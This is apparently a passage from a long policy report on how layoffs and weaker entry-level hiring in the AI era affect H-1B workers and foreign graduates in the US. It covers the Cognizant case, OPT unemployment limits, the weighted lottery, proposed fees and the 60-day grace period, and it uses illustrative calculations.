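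The count doesn't show which workers lost their jobs. If Meta's 21,000 cuts had all been in the United States and made at random, about 3,150 would have been H-1B workers. The institute found news reports of at least 300. Journalists hear about only some cases, so the gap doesn't establish whether Meta protected its visa holders.

In the table, more than half of the approvals, about 18,700, went to companies with no recorded layoffs, and most of those companies were outsourcing firms. In that downturn, the typical new H-1B worker at an outsourcing firm had a safer job than one at Amazon. The institute used the layoff list as of 21 March 2023, so it would have missed any later cuts.

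#### The Cognizant case

Much better evidence about who is chosen for dismissal comes from *Palmer v. Cognizant*, filed in federal court in Los Angeles in 2017. The plaintiffs said that Cognizant had left them "on the bench" (employed but without a project) for five weeks, dismissed them, and replaced them with "visa-ready" workers from India. Cognizant denied discriminating and said it complied with US visa law. A jury found against Cognizant in October 2024.

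In December 2025, Chief Judge Dolly Gee also ruled that Cognizant's reliance on H-1B workers had unlawfully harmed employees who were not Indian or South Asian, as Bloomberg Government's *Cognizant’s Non-Indian Employees Harmed by H-1B Visa Approach* (2025) reported. She cited from the bench termination rates of 30% for staff without visas and 3% for visa holders, according to The Dallas Express' *Texas tech giant Cognizant slammed again in landmark H-1B ruling*. She found that Cognizant routinely applied for more H-1B workers than it had openings for, so that it would have people ready to travel. A Cognizant executive had already conceded in court that the company dismissed US workers at ten times the rate of H-1B holders in the year the suit began, according to Law360's *Christy Palmer et al v. Cognizant Technology Solutions Corporation et al*.

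A tenfold difference is too large to dismiss, but it isn't clear how much of it comes from the visa. About 99% of Cognizant's visa holders were of Indian origin, so a preference for Indian staff and a preference for visa holders would look almost the same in these figures. Some visa holders may also have returned to India when their projects ended, and so not been counted as dismissed. The rates also apply to people waiting for their next project, which hardly happens at a company like Google.

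Other IT services firms may behave differently. Four former employees of Tata Consultancy Services filed a similar lawsuit, alleging that it had fired 12.6% of its non-South Asian staff in the United States since 2011, a higher rate than for South Asians. Scroll.in reported that a jury in Oakland cleared the company in 2018.

In July 2026 a judge asked Meta to explain its layoffs in a lawsuit alleging AI discrimination, and four of the affected employees are on visas (Chowdhury 2026, *Meta layoffs put four employees on visa at risk of leaving US*). The case may produce more court records.

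#### Pressure to dismiss visa holders

The Cognizant verdict gives other employers a reason not to favour visa holders. Mondaq's legal commentary *IT firm found liable for intentional discrimination* warned that companies that do so may have to pay damages, and that even a neutral policy can be unlawful if it falls much more heavily on one group. A lawyer reviewing a list of planned layoffs will now notice if it includes hardly any visa holders.

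The effect of sponsorship costs is harder to assess. Keeping a visa holder means paying for extensions and perhaps a green card. The $100,000 fee made it much more expensive to hire a replacement from abroad, although a US judge had ruled the fee unlawful by June 2026. US consulates received 91% fewer H-1B petitions between September 2025 and May 2026 than a year earlier, according to Forum Together's *Recent H1B Actions* (2026). But a company can avoid both the fee and the lottery by recruiting an H-1B worker from another US employer, so for an ordinary software job, keeping a visa holder probably saves little.

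The government has made it riskier for employers to be seen favouring foreign staff. In September 2025 the US Department of Labor launched Project Firewall, an enforcement drive in which the labor secretary personally approves investigations of H-1B employers. A year later the department stopped processing new green card applications from Cognizant. The inspector general spoke of threats to American workers but gave no specific allegations, and the material he released identified no criminal charges. The department also suspended Cloudera, a software company, for 180 days for allegedly favouring foreign workers in hiring, according to the department's *US departments of Labor, Justice announce enforcement actions against Cloudera Inc*.

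In October 2026 the administration suspended eight more companies, including Microsoft. *Trump admin suspends green cards to Microsoft* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that Vice President JD Vance accused Microsoft of replacing American workers with "foreign indentured servants". Microsoft replied that 80% of its roughly 6,000 H-1B filings in the last fiscal year were for people it already employed, and that the rest equalled 1% of its US workforce. In Marketplace's *Is the H-1B visa program taking jobs from American-born workers?* (2026), the economist Zeke Hernandez rejected the broader claim that the programme takes jobs from Americans.

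It is reasonable to expect some employers to respond by dismissing more visa holders, but there is no evidence yet that they have. The suspensions could also end a worker's job without a layoff. They do not cover H-1B petitions, according to Outlook Business' *Cognizant caught in crosshairs as US freezes its green card filings*, but a 180-day suspension could stop an employer from starting the green card process in time for an engineer near the end of her fifth year. She would then reach the six-year limit and lose her job even though her employer wanted to keep her.

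### How many people a layoff rate would affect

A simple calculation gives an idea of how much these arguments matter. It rests on three assumptions:

- There are 440,000 H-1B workers in computer-related jobs, near the middle of the rough range of 430,000 to 455,000.
- Employers lay off 5% of all software workers in a year. This is an illustration, not an estimate.
- Nobody loses a job twice in the same year.

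If employers chose at random, 5% of 440,000 H-1B workers, or 22,000 people, would lose their jobs. If visa holders were 20% more likely than other software workers to lose their jobs, the rate would be 6%, or 26,400 people. If they were 20% less likely, it would be 4%, or 17,600 people.

| Layoff rate for other software workers | H-1B risk 20% lower | Same risk | H-1B risk 20% higher |
|---|---|---|---|
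| 2% | 7,040 | 8,800 | 10,560 |
| 5% | 17,600 | 22,000 | 26,400 |
| 10% | 35,200 | 44,000 | 52,800 |

At least within this range, the overall layoff rate matters more than the difference in risk. Visa holders would lose more jobs in a year with 10% layoffs and a risk 20% lower than other workers' than in a year with 5% layoffs and a risk 20% higher. The difference would matter much more if it were as wide as the one on Cognizant's bench. At a tenth of other workers' risk, only 2,200 H-1B workers would lose their jobs at the 5% rate. However, one firm's record is not a sound basis for estimating the risk across the whole industry.

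AI would account for about 4,600 of these 22,000 layoffs if employers were right to blame it for 21% of job cuts in 2026.

The calculation also leaves out people who quit before they could be laid off. IBTimes UK's *Big Tech Layoffs* (2026) reported that foreign workers on visas were quitting Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle to join employers that seemed more stable, start businesses or move abroad. If many visa holders do this, layoff figures will understate how many have left because of the cuts.

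## What do fewer entry-level jobs mean for foreign graduates?

Foreign graduates of US universities can lose the right to stay without being laid off, because the government limits how many days they may be unemployed after their degree. When employers hire fewer beginners, graduates use up more of those days looking for a first job. They also have less time to find an employer to sponsor them for H-1B status, and the H-1B lottery now gives the lowest-paid jobs the worst odds. The 19% employment gap for young workers in AI-exposed occupations comes from reduced hiring, so it affects graduates first.

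### How Optional Practical Training works

OPT lets a foreign student work in her field for 12 months after finishing a degree. Graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), including computer science, can apply for another 24 months. According to Swarthmore College's *OPT & Unemployment*, a graduate may be unemployed for no more than 90 days in the first 12 months, and the extension raises that limit by only 60 days, to 150 over the full 36 months.

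The count of a graduate's days without a job begins on the start date on her work permit, whether or not she has found work, according to Stanford University's *Optional Practical Training (OPT)*. Days she spends abroad without a job count too. She can stop the count by working at least 20 hours a week in her field, and in the first 12 months the work can be unpaid. A programmer with no offers could volunteer for a charity, if she can afford to. During the STEM extension, only paid work stops the count, according to William & Mary's *STEM OPT & Unemployment*.

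A graduate who exceeds the unemployment limit has violated her status. She can leave the country, enrol in another course or try to change to another status. The government may end her student record automatically, and the University of Houston's *90/150 Day Unemployment Rules* warns that the government can also count the violation against her in later immigration applications.

To get the extension, a graduate needs a qualifying employer and must have been unemployed for no more than 90 days so far. Volunteering can count as employment during the first year, but it doesn't qualify her for the second.

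Slower hiring pushes more foreign graduates past the 90-day limit on unemployment, even if every graduate who has a job keeps it. Suppose a graduate has the same chance of finding a job each day. If the search takes 60 days on average, about 22% of graduates would still be looking after 90 days. If it takes 75 days on average, about 30% would. These search times are hypothetical, and graduates who start looking before their degree ends are less likely to reach the limit.

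### A first job in the fourth month

Suppose a student finishes a master's in computer science on 15 May 2026. Students have to complete the first 12 months of OPT within 14 months of graduating, according to Above the Law's *Imminent Changes to International Student Visas Will Have Major Impact* (2026), so she has to start by mid-July to get the full year. She chooses 1 June as her OPT start date and finds a job that begins on 24 August.

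| Date | Event | Unemployed days used |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | OPT begins | 0 of 90 |
| 24 August 2026 | First job begins | 84 of 90 |
| March 2027 | First H-1B lottery, if her employer enters her | 84 of 90 |
| 1 June 2027 | 24-month extension begins | 84 of 150 |
| March 2028 and March 2029 | Second and third lotteries | 84 of 150 |
| 31 May 2029 | OPT ends | 84 of 150 |

If the job had started a week later, she would have been unemployed for 91 days and out of status. She will have six days to find another if she loses it in November 2026, or 66 if she loses it in 2028. Her first search used 84 of the 150 days of unemployment she is allowed over three years.

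She could have chosen 14 July as her start date and used only 41 days by 24 August. But she would have had to turn down any job that started before then, and she had to choose without knowing how long her search would take.

### From OPT to H-1B

The software industry relies heavily on the H-1B lottery to hire foreign graduates. Between fiscal 2020 and 2024, employers filed about 94,900 petitions a year under the cap, according to the Department of Homeland Security's *Weighted Selection Process for Registrants and Petitioners* (2025), the regulation that created the new lottery. About 69% were for computing jobs, and just over half were for people with a US master's degree or higher. Bloomberg Law's *Workers’ H-1B Lottery Wins Boosted Under New Trump Framework* (2026) reported that people hired from abroad made up four in ten new H-1B employees in recent years. If the same share applied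 to computing, roughly 39,000 of the computing petitions each year were for people already in the country, many of them recent graduates.

An employer registers a graduate for the lottery in March and pays a $215 fee. If USCIS selects her, the employer has 90 days from 1 April to file the full petition, and she can start work in H-1B status on 1 October at the earliest. If her OPT runs out in between, a "cap-gap" extension can cover the wait, but the unemployment limits still apply.

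USCIS first draws from everyone registered to fill the ordinary places. It then draws from the remaining people with US master's degrees or higher to fill the places reserved for them. Our graduate would be in the first draw and, if not selected, the second.

The Department of Labor sets four wage levels for each occupation in each area, and USCIS now gives a worker one entry in the H-1B lottery for each level her offered salary reaches. If several employers register her, USCIS uses the lowest level among their offers, so a second offer at a lower level can reduce her chances.

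| Wage level | Entries | Share of past cap petitions | Average salary, fiscal 2024 | Odds in the old lottery | Estimated odds in the new one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (entry) | 1 | 28% | $85,006 | 29.6% | 15.3% |
| II (qualified) | 2 | 55% | $103,071 | 29.6% | 30.6% |
| III (experienced) | 3 | 12% | $131,454 | 29.6% | 45.9% |
| IV (fully competent) | 4 | 5% | $162,528 | 29.6% | 61.2% |

The Department of Homeland Security estimated these odds by calculating the chance that one entry would win and multiplying it by two, three or four. This is slightly wrong, because a person can win only once and her other entries then drop out. Correcting for this gives odds of about 17%, 31%, 43% and 52% for one, two, three and four entries. The department acknowledged that its method was an approximation. It also assumed that employers would not raise salaries to improve their odds.

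#### The first weighted round

Beginners fared better in the first weighted lottery, in March 2026, than those estimates suggested, because employers submitted far fewer registrations. The total was 211,600, down 38.5% from 343,981 a year earlier, according to SHRM's *USCIS Reaches FY2027 H-1B Visa Cap*. Immigration lawyers told Bloomberg Law that the main reason was the $100,000 fee on workers hired from abroad, which does not apply to graduates already in the country. Several law firms reported that USCIS had selected well over half of their clients' candidates, compared with about one in three in earlier years.

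Level I jobs received 17.7% of H-1B places, according to WR Immigration's *H-1B Cap Reached*, compared with 28% of petitions in the five years the department studied. People with US advanced degrees received 71.5%, up from 57% the year before. USCIS said it was "closing the door" on low-wage workers, but a fellow at the Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours skilled immigration, told the Miami Herald that the shift was modest.

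The preliminary figures don't include the odds for each wage level, but they can be roughly estimated. If USCIS selected 94,900 of 211,600 people and the mix of wage levels was the same as before, the odds at level I were about 28%, almost the same as in the old lottery. The same calculation predicts that level I would receive 17% of the places, close to its actual share. The law firms' results suggest that USCIS selected more than 94,900 people, so the true odds were probably higher.

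A beginner whose employer entered her in the 2026 lottery therefore probably had odds no worse than she would have had under the old rules in a normal year. Her odds were still much lower than a senior colleague's, and they would fall towards the department's estimate if courts permanently removed the fee and employers resumed recruiting abroad.

### Why weighting hurts junior staff when hiring is weak

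The weighting hurts software less than some other fields. Most petitions for computing jobs are at level II, where the department expects the odds to rise slightly. Most petitions for civil engineers have been at level I, so those engineers stand to lose far more. A large technology company that pays new graduates well can also get them two or more entries.

Graduates whose first job pays the entry-level rate are most at risk. Their employers could raise the salary, but the average gap between levels I and II is about $18,000 a year. An employer that needs fewer beginners, or can choose among many, has little reason to pay that much more to improve one graduate's chances.

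Employers' preference for senior staff also makes a beginner's single entry less likely to be selected. Xiao Wang, chief executive of the immigration services company Boundless, told Bloomberg Law that technology firms investing in AI were hiring fewer people and prioritizing senior roles. If 10% of all candidates in a pool of the size the department assumed moved from level I to level IV, there would be more entries for the same number of places. By the department's method, the odds at level I would fall from 15% to 13%.

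A graduate with three years of OPT who finds a job quickly can usually enter the H-1B lottery three times. One who is hired after March, or whose employer wants to see a year's work before sponsoring her, may be able to enter only twice.

| Lotteries entered | Old lottery | Level I | Level II |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 30% | 15% | 31% |
| Two | 50% | 28% | 52% |
| Three | 65% | 39% | 67% |

These are the chances of winning at least once, using the department's estimates and assuming the odds stay the same each year. Many graduates get raises, though, and someone who entered once at level I and twice at level II would have a 59% chance. Missing the first lottery would lower that to 52%, so a slow start reduces a graduate's chances less if their pay then rises. Graduates outside STEM have only 12 months of OPT, so they usually get just one lottery.

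### The fixed-term rule for students

Foreign students may currently stay for as long as they comply with the terms of their status, an arrangement called "duration of status." On 17 July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security published a rule to replace it with fixed terms. According to Faegre Drinker's *DHS Final Rule Ending Duration of Status Effective September 15, 2026* (2026), the government would admit students for the length of their course, up to four years, and those who needed longer, including for OPT, would generally have to apply to USCIS for an extension. Students would have 30 days to leave after their course, down from 60.

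A graduate moving to OPT would need two approvals, one for her work permit and one for her extra time in the country. The law firm Morgan Lewis warned in *New F-1 Rule Could Delay OPT Hiring and Interrupt Employment* (2026) of delayed start dates and gaps in employment. A delay could also shorten the time she can work, because of the 14-month limit. She would have to apply for the work permit within 30 days of finishing her course, instead of 60.

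The rule would also remove a common fallback for graduates who lose the lottery, which is to enrol in a second master's degree that allows them to work from the first day. A student who had finished a master's could enrol only at a higher level, which in practice means a doctorate. The same restriction would apply to someone who was running out of unemployment days and wanted to go back to university.

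The department says it needs the rule to check on students more often, for security and to catch people who overstay. Higher education organisations sued on 18 August, arguing that the department had no evidence of this need and had not properly considered the effect on universities. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS publishes a rule to establish a fixed time-period of admission* (2026) reports that a federal court in Massachusetts postponed the rule on 14 September, the day before it was due to take effect. The court declined to strike the rule down yet, so it could still take effect if the government wins.

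### Proposals to restrict OPT

Critics argue that Optional Practical Training (OPT) should not exist in its present form, because the government created it by regulation and Congress never authorised it. Senator Eric Schmitt's office makes this argument in *Upon Senator Schmitt’s Request, DHS Commits to Review and Re-Evaluate OPT Program* (2026). In a letter dated 9 January 2026, the Department of Homeland Security confirmed that it was reconsidering how long OPT should last and whom it should cover. A separate regulation on practical training is on its agenda.

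In October the Department of Homeland Security's *Optional Practical Training Fees* (2026) proposed charging for OPT instead, with a fee of $70,000 for a student's first period and $30,000 for any later one, to fight fraud and protect US workers. The university would have to pay before recommending a student for OPT. Universities would presumably pass on the cost, and a computer science graduate who used all three years would owe $100,000, or 39% of the average level I salary over those years.

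The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby whose members hire these graduates, opposes the fee. In the Chamber's submission, *Comment on NPRM to Impose Fee on Optional Practical Training*, Shen (2026) argued that the law lets the department recover only the cost of its services and that the proposed amounts are unrelated to that cost. He also pointed out that the money would not go towards fighting fraud. The Chamber accepts that OPT has a fraud problem but wants narrower measures against it.

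The strongest argument for restricting OPT is that its participants compete with young Americans for a shrinking number of entry-level jobs. A fee this large would probably reduce that competition. It would affect graduates in ordinary first jobs most, because a few employers could afford to pay it for exceptional candidates. If the problem is a shortage of entry-level jobs, the fee would change who gets the remaining ones without creating more, and some employers might move the work abroad.

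In August the Department of Homeland Security had also proposed a $103,265 fee on every H-1B petition under the cap, in *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026). Unlike the existing fee on workers from abroad, it would apply to graduates already in the country. If both proposals were adopted, keeping one computer science graduate through three years of OPT and into H-1B status would cost more than $203,000 in these fees alone. Neither can take effect until the department has considered the public comments and issued a final rule.

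## What happens under US law when a sponsored worker is laid off?

Foreign workers who lose a sponsored job in the United States may normally stay for up to 60 days or until their current approval expires, whichever comes first. During that time, they can work only for a new sponsor. Before it ends, a new employer has to petition for them, or they have to apply for another status or leave. Since 2025, immigration lawyers have reported that officials are refusing more of these applications and have started deportation cases against some workers who met the deadline.

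### The 60-day rule

The grace period comes from a regulation, 8 CFR 214.1(l)(2), that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) adopted in 2016. It covers workers in H-1B, L-1, O-1 and TN status and a few smaller categories, along with their families. Workers who resign get it too, according to the National Law Review, a legal news publication. In September 2026 DHS proposed ending the grace period, but it remains in force.

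The grace period of up to 60 days starts the day after the job ends. In March 2023, USCIS said a job typically ends on the last day for which the employer pays a salary, the National Law Review reported, so paid notice gives a worker more time. Federal law requires companies with 100 or more employees to give 60 days' notice of most mass layoffs, and an engineer who stays on the payroll for those 60 days has about four months to find a sponsor. Lump-sum severance pay doesn't delay the grace period, because the job has already ended. It is less clear whether the grace period starts during paid leave, when a worker stays on the payroll but has no work to do. The 2023 wording suggests that it doesn't, but USCIS has since archived its guidance for laid-off workers, so a cautious engineer would count from the last day of actual work.

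The 60 days are consecutive and include weekends. An engineer with only three weeks left on his approval has three weeks. (If a border officer added 10 days to his stay when he last entered the country, he may have those as well.)

Each approval comes with one grace period. If an engineer finds a job after 20 days, he can't save the other 40 for later, and he gets a new 60 days only when USCIS approves the new employer's petition. He can start the new job as soon as the employer files, but if the company lays him off before USCIS decides, he may have no grace period left. The employer can shorten the wait by paying nearly $3,000 for USCIS to act within 15 working days.

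Officials can also shorten the 60-day grace period or refuse it. According to DHS's 2016 final rule, *Retention of EB–1, EB–2, and EB–3 Immigrant Workers*, an officer decides this when a new employer asks to extend the worker's stay or change his status, so a laid-off engineer cannot be sure in the first week how many days he has. Unauthorised work, fraud, security concerns or a criminal conviction can count against him. If he drives for a delivery app in the third week, for example, he may learn months later that USCIS has refused him the grace period.

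### Why DHS chose 60 days

Before 17 January 2017, workers had no grace period and were generally out of status the day after the job ended, according to the law firm Manifest Law (2026). A new employer could ask USCIS to overlook the gap. SHRM, an association for human resources staff, says the agency was historically reluctant to forgive more than 30 days.

DHS wanted workers who lost their jobs to be able to look for new ones without violating their status, and it wanted to make it easier for employers to hire them. The department saw the rule as furthering the aims of the 2000 law that created portability. Congress had passed that law partly because an employer's control over a worker's status could lead to exploitation, but portability alone mostly helped workers who were still employed.

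Many commenters on the draft rule asked for a grace period of 90 or 120 days, and some pointed out that employers often take 8 to 12 weeks (56 to 84 days) to recruit. An engineer who applied for a job on the first day of the grace period could easily run out of time. DHS kept the limit at 60 days to encourage workers to act quickly, and allowed only one grace period per approval to prevent abuse.

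### Ways to stay in the country

A laid-off H-1B worker has up to six ways to stay, though most qualify for only two or three. The costs in this table are approximate and exclude legal fees.

| Route | Government fees | When the worker can take a job | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| New H-1B sponsor | Up to $7,400, mostly paid by the employer | As soon as the employer files | USCIS refuses the petition after he has started |
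| Visitor status | $450 | Never as a visitor | USCIS refuses it, and he loses a job offer too |
| Spouse's dependant | $450 | Only if the spouse is well advanced in the green card process | Months or years without pay |
| Student status | $800, plus tuition | Limited campus work at first | USCIS doubts that he will go home afterwards |
| Green card application | $1,400, plus a work permit fee | When USCIS issues a work permit | The job offer behind the application has gone |
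| Compelling-circumstances permit | $500 | When USCIS issues the permit | USCIS finds his hardship too ordinary |

#### A new sponsor

According to Brown Immigration Law's *Impact of Employment Termination on Nonimmigrant Status*, the best option is for a new employer to file an H-1B petition before the grace period or the current approval ends. The employer first needs the Department of Labor to certify its promises about wages and working conditions, which takes up to seven working days. The engineer can start work under the portability rule once USCIS receives the petition, provided he entered the country lawfully and hasn't worked without permission since.

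If USCIS refuses the second employer's petition, the worker has to stop work at once. DHS says he may have a grace period if his old approval has not expired, but a laid-off engineer has usually used that grace period already. He can move to a third employer while the second employer's petition is pending, but if his old approval has expired by the time USCIS refuses that petition, the agency must also refuse to extend his stay for the third employer.

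When a laid-off worker is waiting for a green card, the approval of his old employer's green card petition normally remains valid even if the employer withdraws the petition, as long as USCIS approved it at least 180 days earlier. He can still use that approval to extend his H-1B status beyond six years with a new sponsor.

Workers in other statuses have a harder time. An L-1 engineer who has never held H-1B status generally has to go through the annual H-1B lottery, so 60 days is rarely enough. TN and O-1 workers have to wait for approval before starting a new job, though Canadians on TN status can avoid much of the wait by applying at the border.

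#### Visitor status

For years, laid-off workers who hadn't found a new sponsor would apply for B-2 visitor status within the 60-day grace period. They could stay lawfully while USCIS considered the application, which often took months, and switch back to H-1B status when an employer petitioned for them. In 2016 DHS listed a change to visitor status among the uses of the grace period. The USCIS website also said that visitors could look for work and attend interviews.

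USCIS archived that web page in spring 2026. Officers had already begun to treat an open-ended job search as incompatible with a visit for pleasure, according to the law firm Duane Morris' *The B-2 “Bridge” Is Collapsing* (2026). They ask for evidence of travel or family plans, enough savings to live on and a plan to leave, and are sceptical of requests for a full six months. USCIS's position is defensible, since B-2 status is meant for tourism, family visits and medical treatment. But the agency issued no new regulation when it changed a practice that workers and employers relied on.

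A job offer can hurt a laid-off worker who has applied for visitor status, because some officers take a new employer's petition as proof that he never meant to be a visitor and refuse his application. USCIS won't decide the new petition until it has approved the visitor application, as Shen (2026) told the government in *Comment on NPRM to Eliminate Post-Termination Grace Period for Certain Nonimmigrant Workers*, on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce. Portability doesn't apply to visitors, so the worker can't start the new job while he waits.

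If USCIS refuses visitor status, he can take the job only by leaving the country and getting an H-1B visa at a consulate. Under the September 2025 proclamation, his new employer would then have owed a $100,000 fee. Judge Leo Sorokin voided the fee in June 2026 in a case brought by 20 states, according to CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*. An appeals court refused to suspend his ruling, the law firm Barnes & Thornburg reported. The administration renewed the fee in September even though it was blocked, according to *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders* (Anderson, 2026). An employer that recruits a worker through a consulate could therefore owe the fee if the government wins its appeal.

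#### A spouse's status, or a return to university

If the engineer's wife has her own H-1B status, he can apply for H-4 status as her dependant. According to Duane Morris, applications for H-4 or student status were not attracting the same scrutiny in May 2026. He can get a work permit in H-4 status only if she has an approved green card petition or has already extended her stay beyond six years because one is pending. Time in H-4 status doesn't count towards his own six-year H-1B limit. When he finds a sponsor, he can't start work until USCIS approves the sponsor's petition.

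A laid-off worker who wants to become a student needs a university place and enough money for the course, and few courses start at a convenient time. The worker also has to show that they intend to return home after their studies, which is harder if an employer has already petitioned for their green card.

#### A green card application

A worker who has reached the front of the green card queue can apply for the green card, stay in the US while USCIS considers the application, and get a permit to work for any employer. In December 2025 DHS cut the maximum length of some work permits, including those for green card applicants, from five years to 18 months (Faegre Drinker, 2026).

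But a laid-off worker's green card application normally depends on a job offer from the employer that petitioned for him. If that employer has dismissed him, he usually needs another one to petition, unless he is accomplished enough to qualify without one. A worker who applied before the layoff is much safer, because once his application has been pending for 180 days, he can move to a similar job and rely on the old petition.

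Employment-based applicants can also apply for a green card if they have been out of status for no more than 180 days since their last lawful entry, so a worker who overstays the grace period by a month can still apply if his turn comes. This is little help to an Indian engineer who joined the queue recently.

#### The compelling-circumstances permit

The 2016 rule also created a one-year work permit for people who have an approved green card petition but are still waiting for their turn in the queue. They must apply before the grace period ends and show compelling circumstances, such as serious illness, retaliation by an employer or substantial harm. Losing a job isn't usually enough by itself, but a worker might qualify if she also needed medical treatment that she couldn't get in her home country.

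The permit lets her work for any employer, but she gives up her H-1B status when she uses it. If she works on the permit for more than 180 days, she generally can't complete her green card application inside the United States without first leaving and re-entering on a visa. DHS described the permit as a stopgap and can renew it a year at a time.

### If none of these works

A worker who stays past the grace period with no petition or application pending is out of status. They generally can't switch to another status from inside the country or use portability, and the government can deport them.

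A laid-off worker who falls out of status normally starts to build up "unlawful presence" only when the end date on his entry record passes, or when USCIS or an immigration judge formally finds that he violated his status. An engineer with permission to stay until 2028 could therefore be out of status for months without a day of unlawful presence. If he builds up more than 180 days and then leaves the country, he can't return for three years, or for ten if he builds up a year or more.

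The government can send a laid-off worker a notice to appear, the document that starts a deportation case in immigration court. In a memo of 28 February 2025, USCIS told its officers to issue one when they deny a request from someone who no longer has lawful status. The law firm Duane Morris says the memo largely exempts workers when USCIS denies an employer's petition for them. A worker who applies for visitor status himself could still get a notice if USCIS denies the application.

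#### Notices sent to workers who met the deadline

The law firm Fredrikson relayed reports from the American Immigration Lawyers Association that USCIS had issued more notices to appear in immigration court after employers withdrew their petitions, even when a new employer had already filed for the worker within the grace period. Fredrikson wrote that judges often dismissed these cases, but only after the cases had disrupted the workers' careers and travel plans.

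The firm gave no numbers. Lawyers mostly see people who are in trouble, so their accounts are good evidence that USCIS has sent such notices, but not of how often. The way the rule works may explain some of the notices. When an employer withdraws a petition, no officer has yet decided whether the worker gets a grace period, so the worker may appear to have no status.

The evidence about refusals of visitor status is better. Duane Morris quoted USCIS's requests for evidence, and anyone can check that the agency archived its guidance. Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *USCIS archives website regarding options for nonimmigrant workers following termination of employment* (2026) also lists a rise in refusals since early 2026, but it again relies on practitioners' accounts. USCIS doesn't appear to publish refusal rates for former H-1B workers, so nobody outside the agency can say whether it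 now refuses a tenth of them or most of them.

### What the employer has to do

An employer that dismisses an H-1B worker must promptly tell USCIS, which then cancels the petition. If the dismissal comes before the worker's approval ends, the employer must also offer to pay the reasonable cost of the worker's journey home. The offer doesn't have to cover family members. Workers who resign have no right to it.

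An employer may still owe a laid-off worker's salary until it has properly ended the job. To decide whether it has, the Department of Labor looks at whether the employer told the worker, told USCIS and offered to pay for the worker's trip home. Employers therefore have a reason to withdraw petitions quickly, although lawyers report that withdrawals now sometimes lead to deportation notices. An employer that wants to help can keep the worker on the payroll for longer, which delays both the withdrawal and the start of the 60-day grace period.

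### Spouses, children and unemployment insurance

A laid-off worker's spouse who has a work permit as an H-4 dependant can generally keep working during the 60 days. If the worker applies to become a visitor, the spouse and children have to apply too. According to Duane Morris, the February 2025 memo gives families less protection from deportation notices than it gives workers, so a spouse could receive a notice when the worker doesn't.

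The family may have to live on savings, because most H-1B workers struggle to get unemployment insurance. Employers pay unemployment tax on H-1B salaries, and federal law lets states count lawfully earned wages toward eligibility. But a claimant also has to be available for work, and during the grace period an H-1B worker can't lawfully take a job until a new sponsor files a petition. The worker can argue that portability would let them start as soon as a sponsor files, but each state runs its own scheme and agencies may decide this differently. Workers whose permits come from a pending green card application don't have this problem, because they can work for anyone.

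### Colleagues waiting for green cards

A layoff can also delay green cards for visa holders who keep their jobs. Their employer must first look for qualified US workers, a term that mainly covers citizens and green card holders. If it has laid off workers in the same or a related occupation, in the same area, within the previous six months, it must also notify the qualified US workers among them about the job and consider them for it. It doesn't have to consider the H-1B workers it laid off.

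An application can fail if even one laid-off US worker is qualified and wants the job. A company that has just dismissed 200 software developers in Seattle would have to consider all the US workers among them for every developer it wants to sponsor there. Many employers prefer to wait out the six months, and Google paused its applications after its 2023 layoffs.

For an engineer in her second year of H-1B status, the delay means a later place in the queue. The delay is more serious for someone near the end of her fifth year, who could reach the six-year limit before she qualifies for an extension.

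The rule is reasonable, because a company shouldn't claim it can't find a US programmer a month after dismissing several. But the rule doesn't distinguish between a small reorganisation and a mass layoff, since dismissing even one person without cause counts as a layoff.

### One engineer's calendar

Suppose the Texas company in the first example had laid off its Indian engineer in August 2026, when his H-1B approval was valid until 30 September 2027.

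| Date | Day of grace period | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 10 August 2026 | – | The company tells him that his job will end |
| 28 August | – | His last day of work and pay |
| 29 August | 1 | The grace period begins |
| 4 September | 7 | The company notifies USCIS and offers him a flight to India |
| 9 October | 42 | A second company offers him a job and sends its wage form to the Department of Labor |
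| 21 October | 54 | The department certifies the form |
| 23 October | 56 | The company's petition reaches USCIS |
| 26 October | 59 | He starts work |
| 27 October | 60 | The grace period would have ended |

If the offer had come a week later, on 16 October, the department might not have certified the form until 27 October, and the company would have had to file its petition that same day. So in practice he had about seven weeks to find a job.

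Now suppose he has no offer by 26 October and applies that day for visitor status for himself, his wife and their children. In December a company offers him a job and petitions for him, but he can't start work. On 15 March 2027 USCIS refuses the visitor application, and the new employer can now hire him only through a consulate abroad.

If the refusal includes a formal finding that he violated his status, his unlawful presence starts on 16 March, and he would have to leave by 11 September 2027 to avoid the three-year bar. Otherwise it starts on 1 October, when his old approval has expired. Either way, he could receive a notice to appear long before then, and he would have had no salary since August 2026.

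## How much difference does the length of the grace period make?

In an ordinary job market, a laid-off visa holder would be about twice as likely to find a new sponsor in 180 days as in the current 60. If AI made job searches twice as long, the chance of finding one in 60 days would fall by nearly half. With no grace period, as the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) proposed in September 2026, a worker dismissed without notice would have almost no chance of finding one in time. These estimates come from a simple model with illustrative inputs, because there seem to be no public figures on how long laid-off H-1B workers take to find a sponsor.

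### A simple model of the search

Suppose a laid-off engineer has the same chance every day of getting an offer from an employer willing to sponsor him. That daily chance is the job-finding rate, r. The chance that he still has no offer after t days is exp(−rt).

He also needs the employer to file a petition before the grace period ends. If the employer takes d days to get its wage form certified and prepare the petition, and the grace period lasts T days, the offer has to come in the first T − d days. The chance of a new petition in time is therefore:

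1 − exp(−r(T − d))

The rate r follows from the median search, the time by which half of searchers have found a job. If the median is 70 days, r is ln 2 / 70, or about 1% a day. If d is 14 days, as it was for the second company in the engineer's calendar in the previous section, a 60-day grace period gives him 46 days to get an offer and a chance of about 37%. A 180-day grace period would give him 166 days and a chance of about 81%.

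| Grace period | Median search of 70 days | Median search of 140 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 30 days | 15% | 8% |
| 60 days | 37% | 20% |
| 90 days | 53% | 31% |
| 120 days | 65% | 41% |
| 180 days | 81% | 56% |

In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' monthly figures for 2025, about half of unemployed people in the United States had been looking for work for less than ten weeks, or seventy days. The figures cover every occupation and include many people with no deadline for finding a job, so they are only a rough guide to how long a software engineer's search takes.

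In the model, half of workers succeed when the grace period equals the median search plus the preparation time. That is 84 days if the median search lasts 70 days, and 154 days if it lasts 140. If the median search doubled from 70 to 140 days, the government would have to extend the grace period to 106 days to keep the chance of success at 37%.

An employer that files in 7 days instead of 14 raises the engineer's chance from 37% to 41%, the same gain as adding a week to the grace period. An employer that takes 21 days lowers it to 32%.

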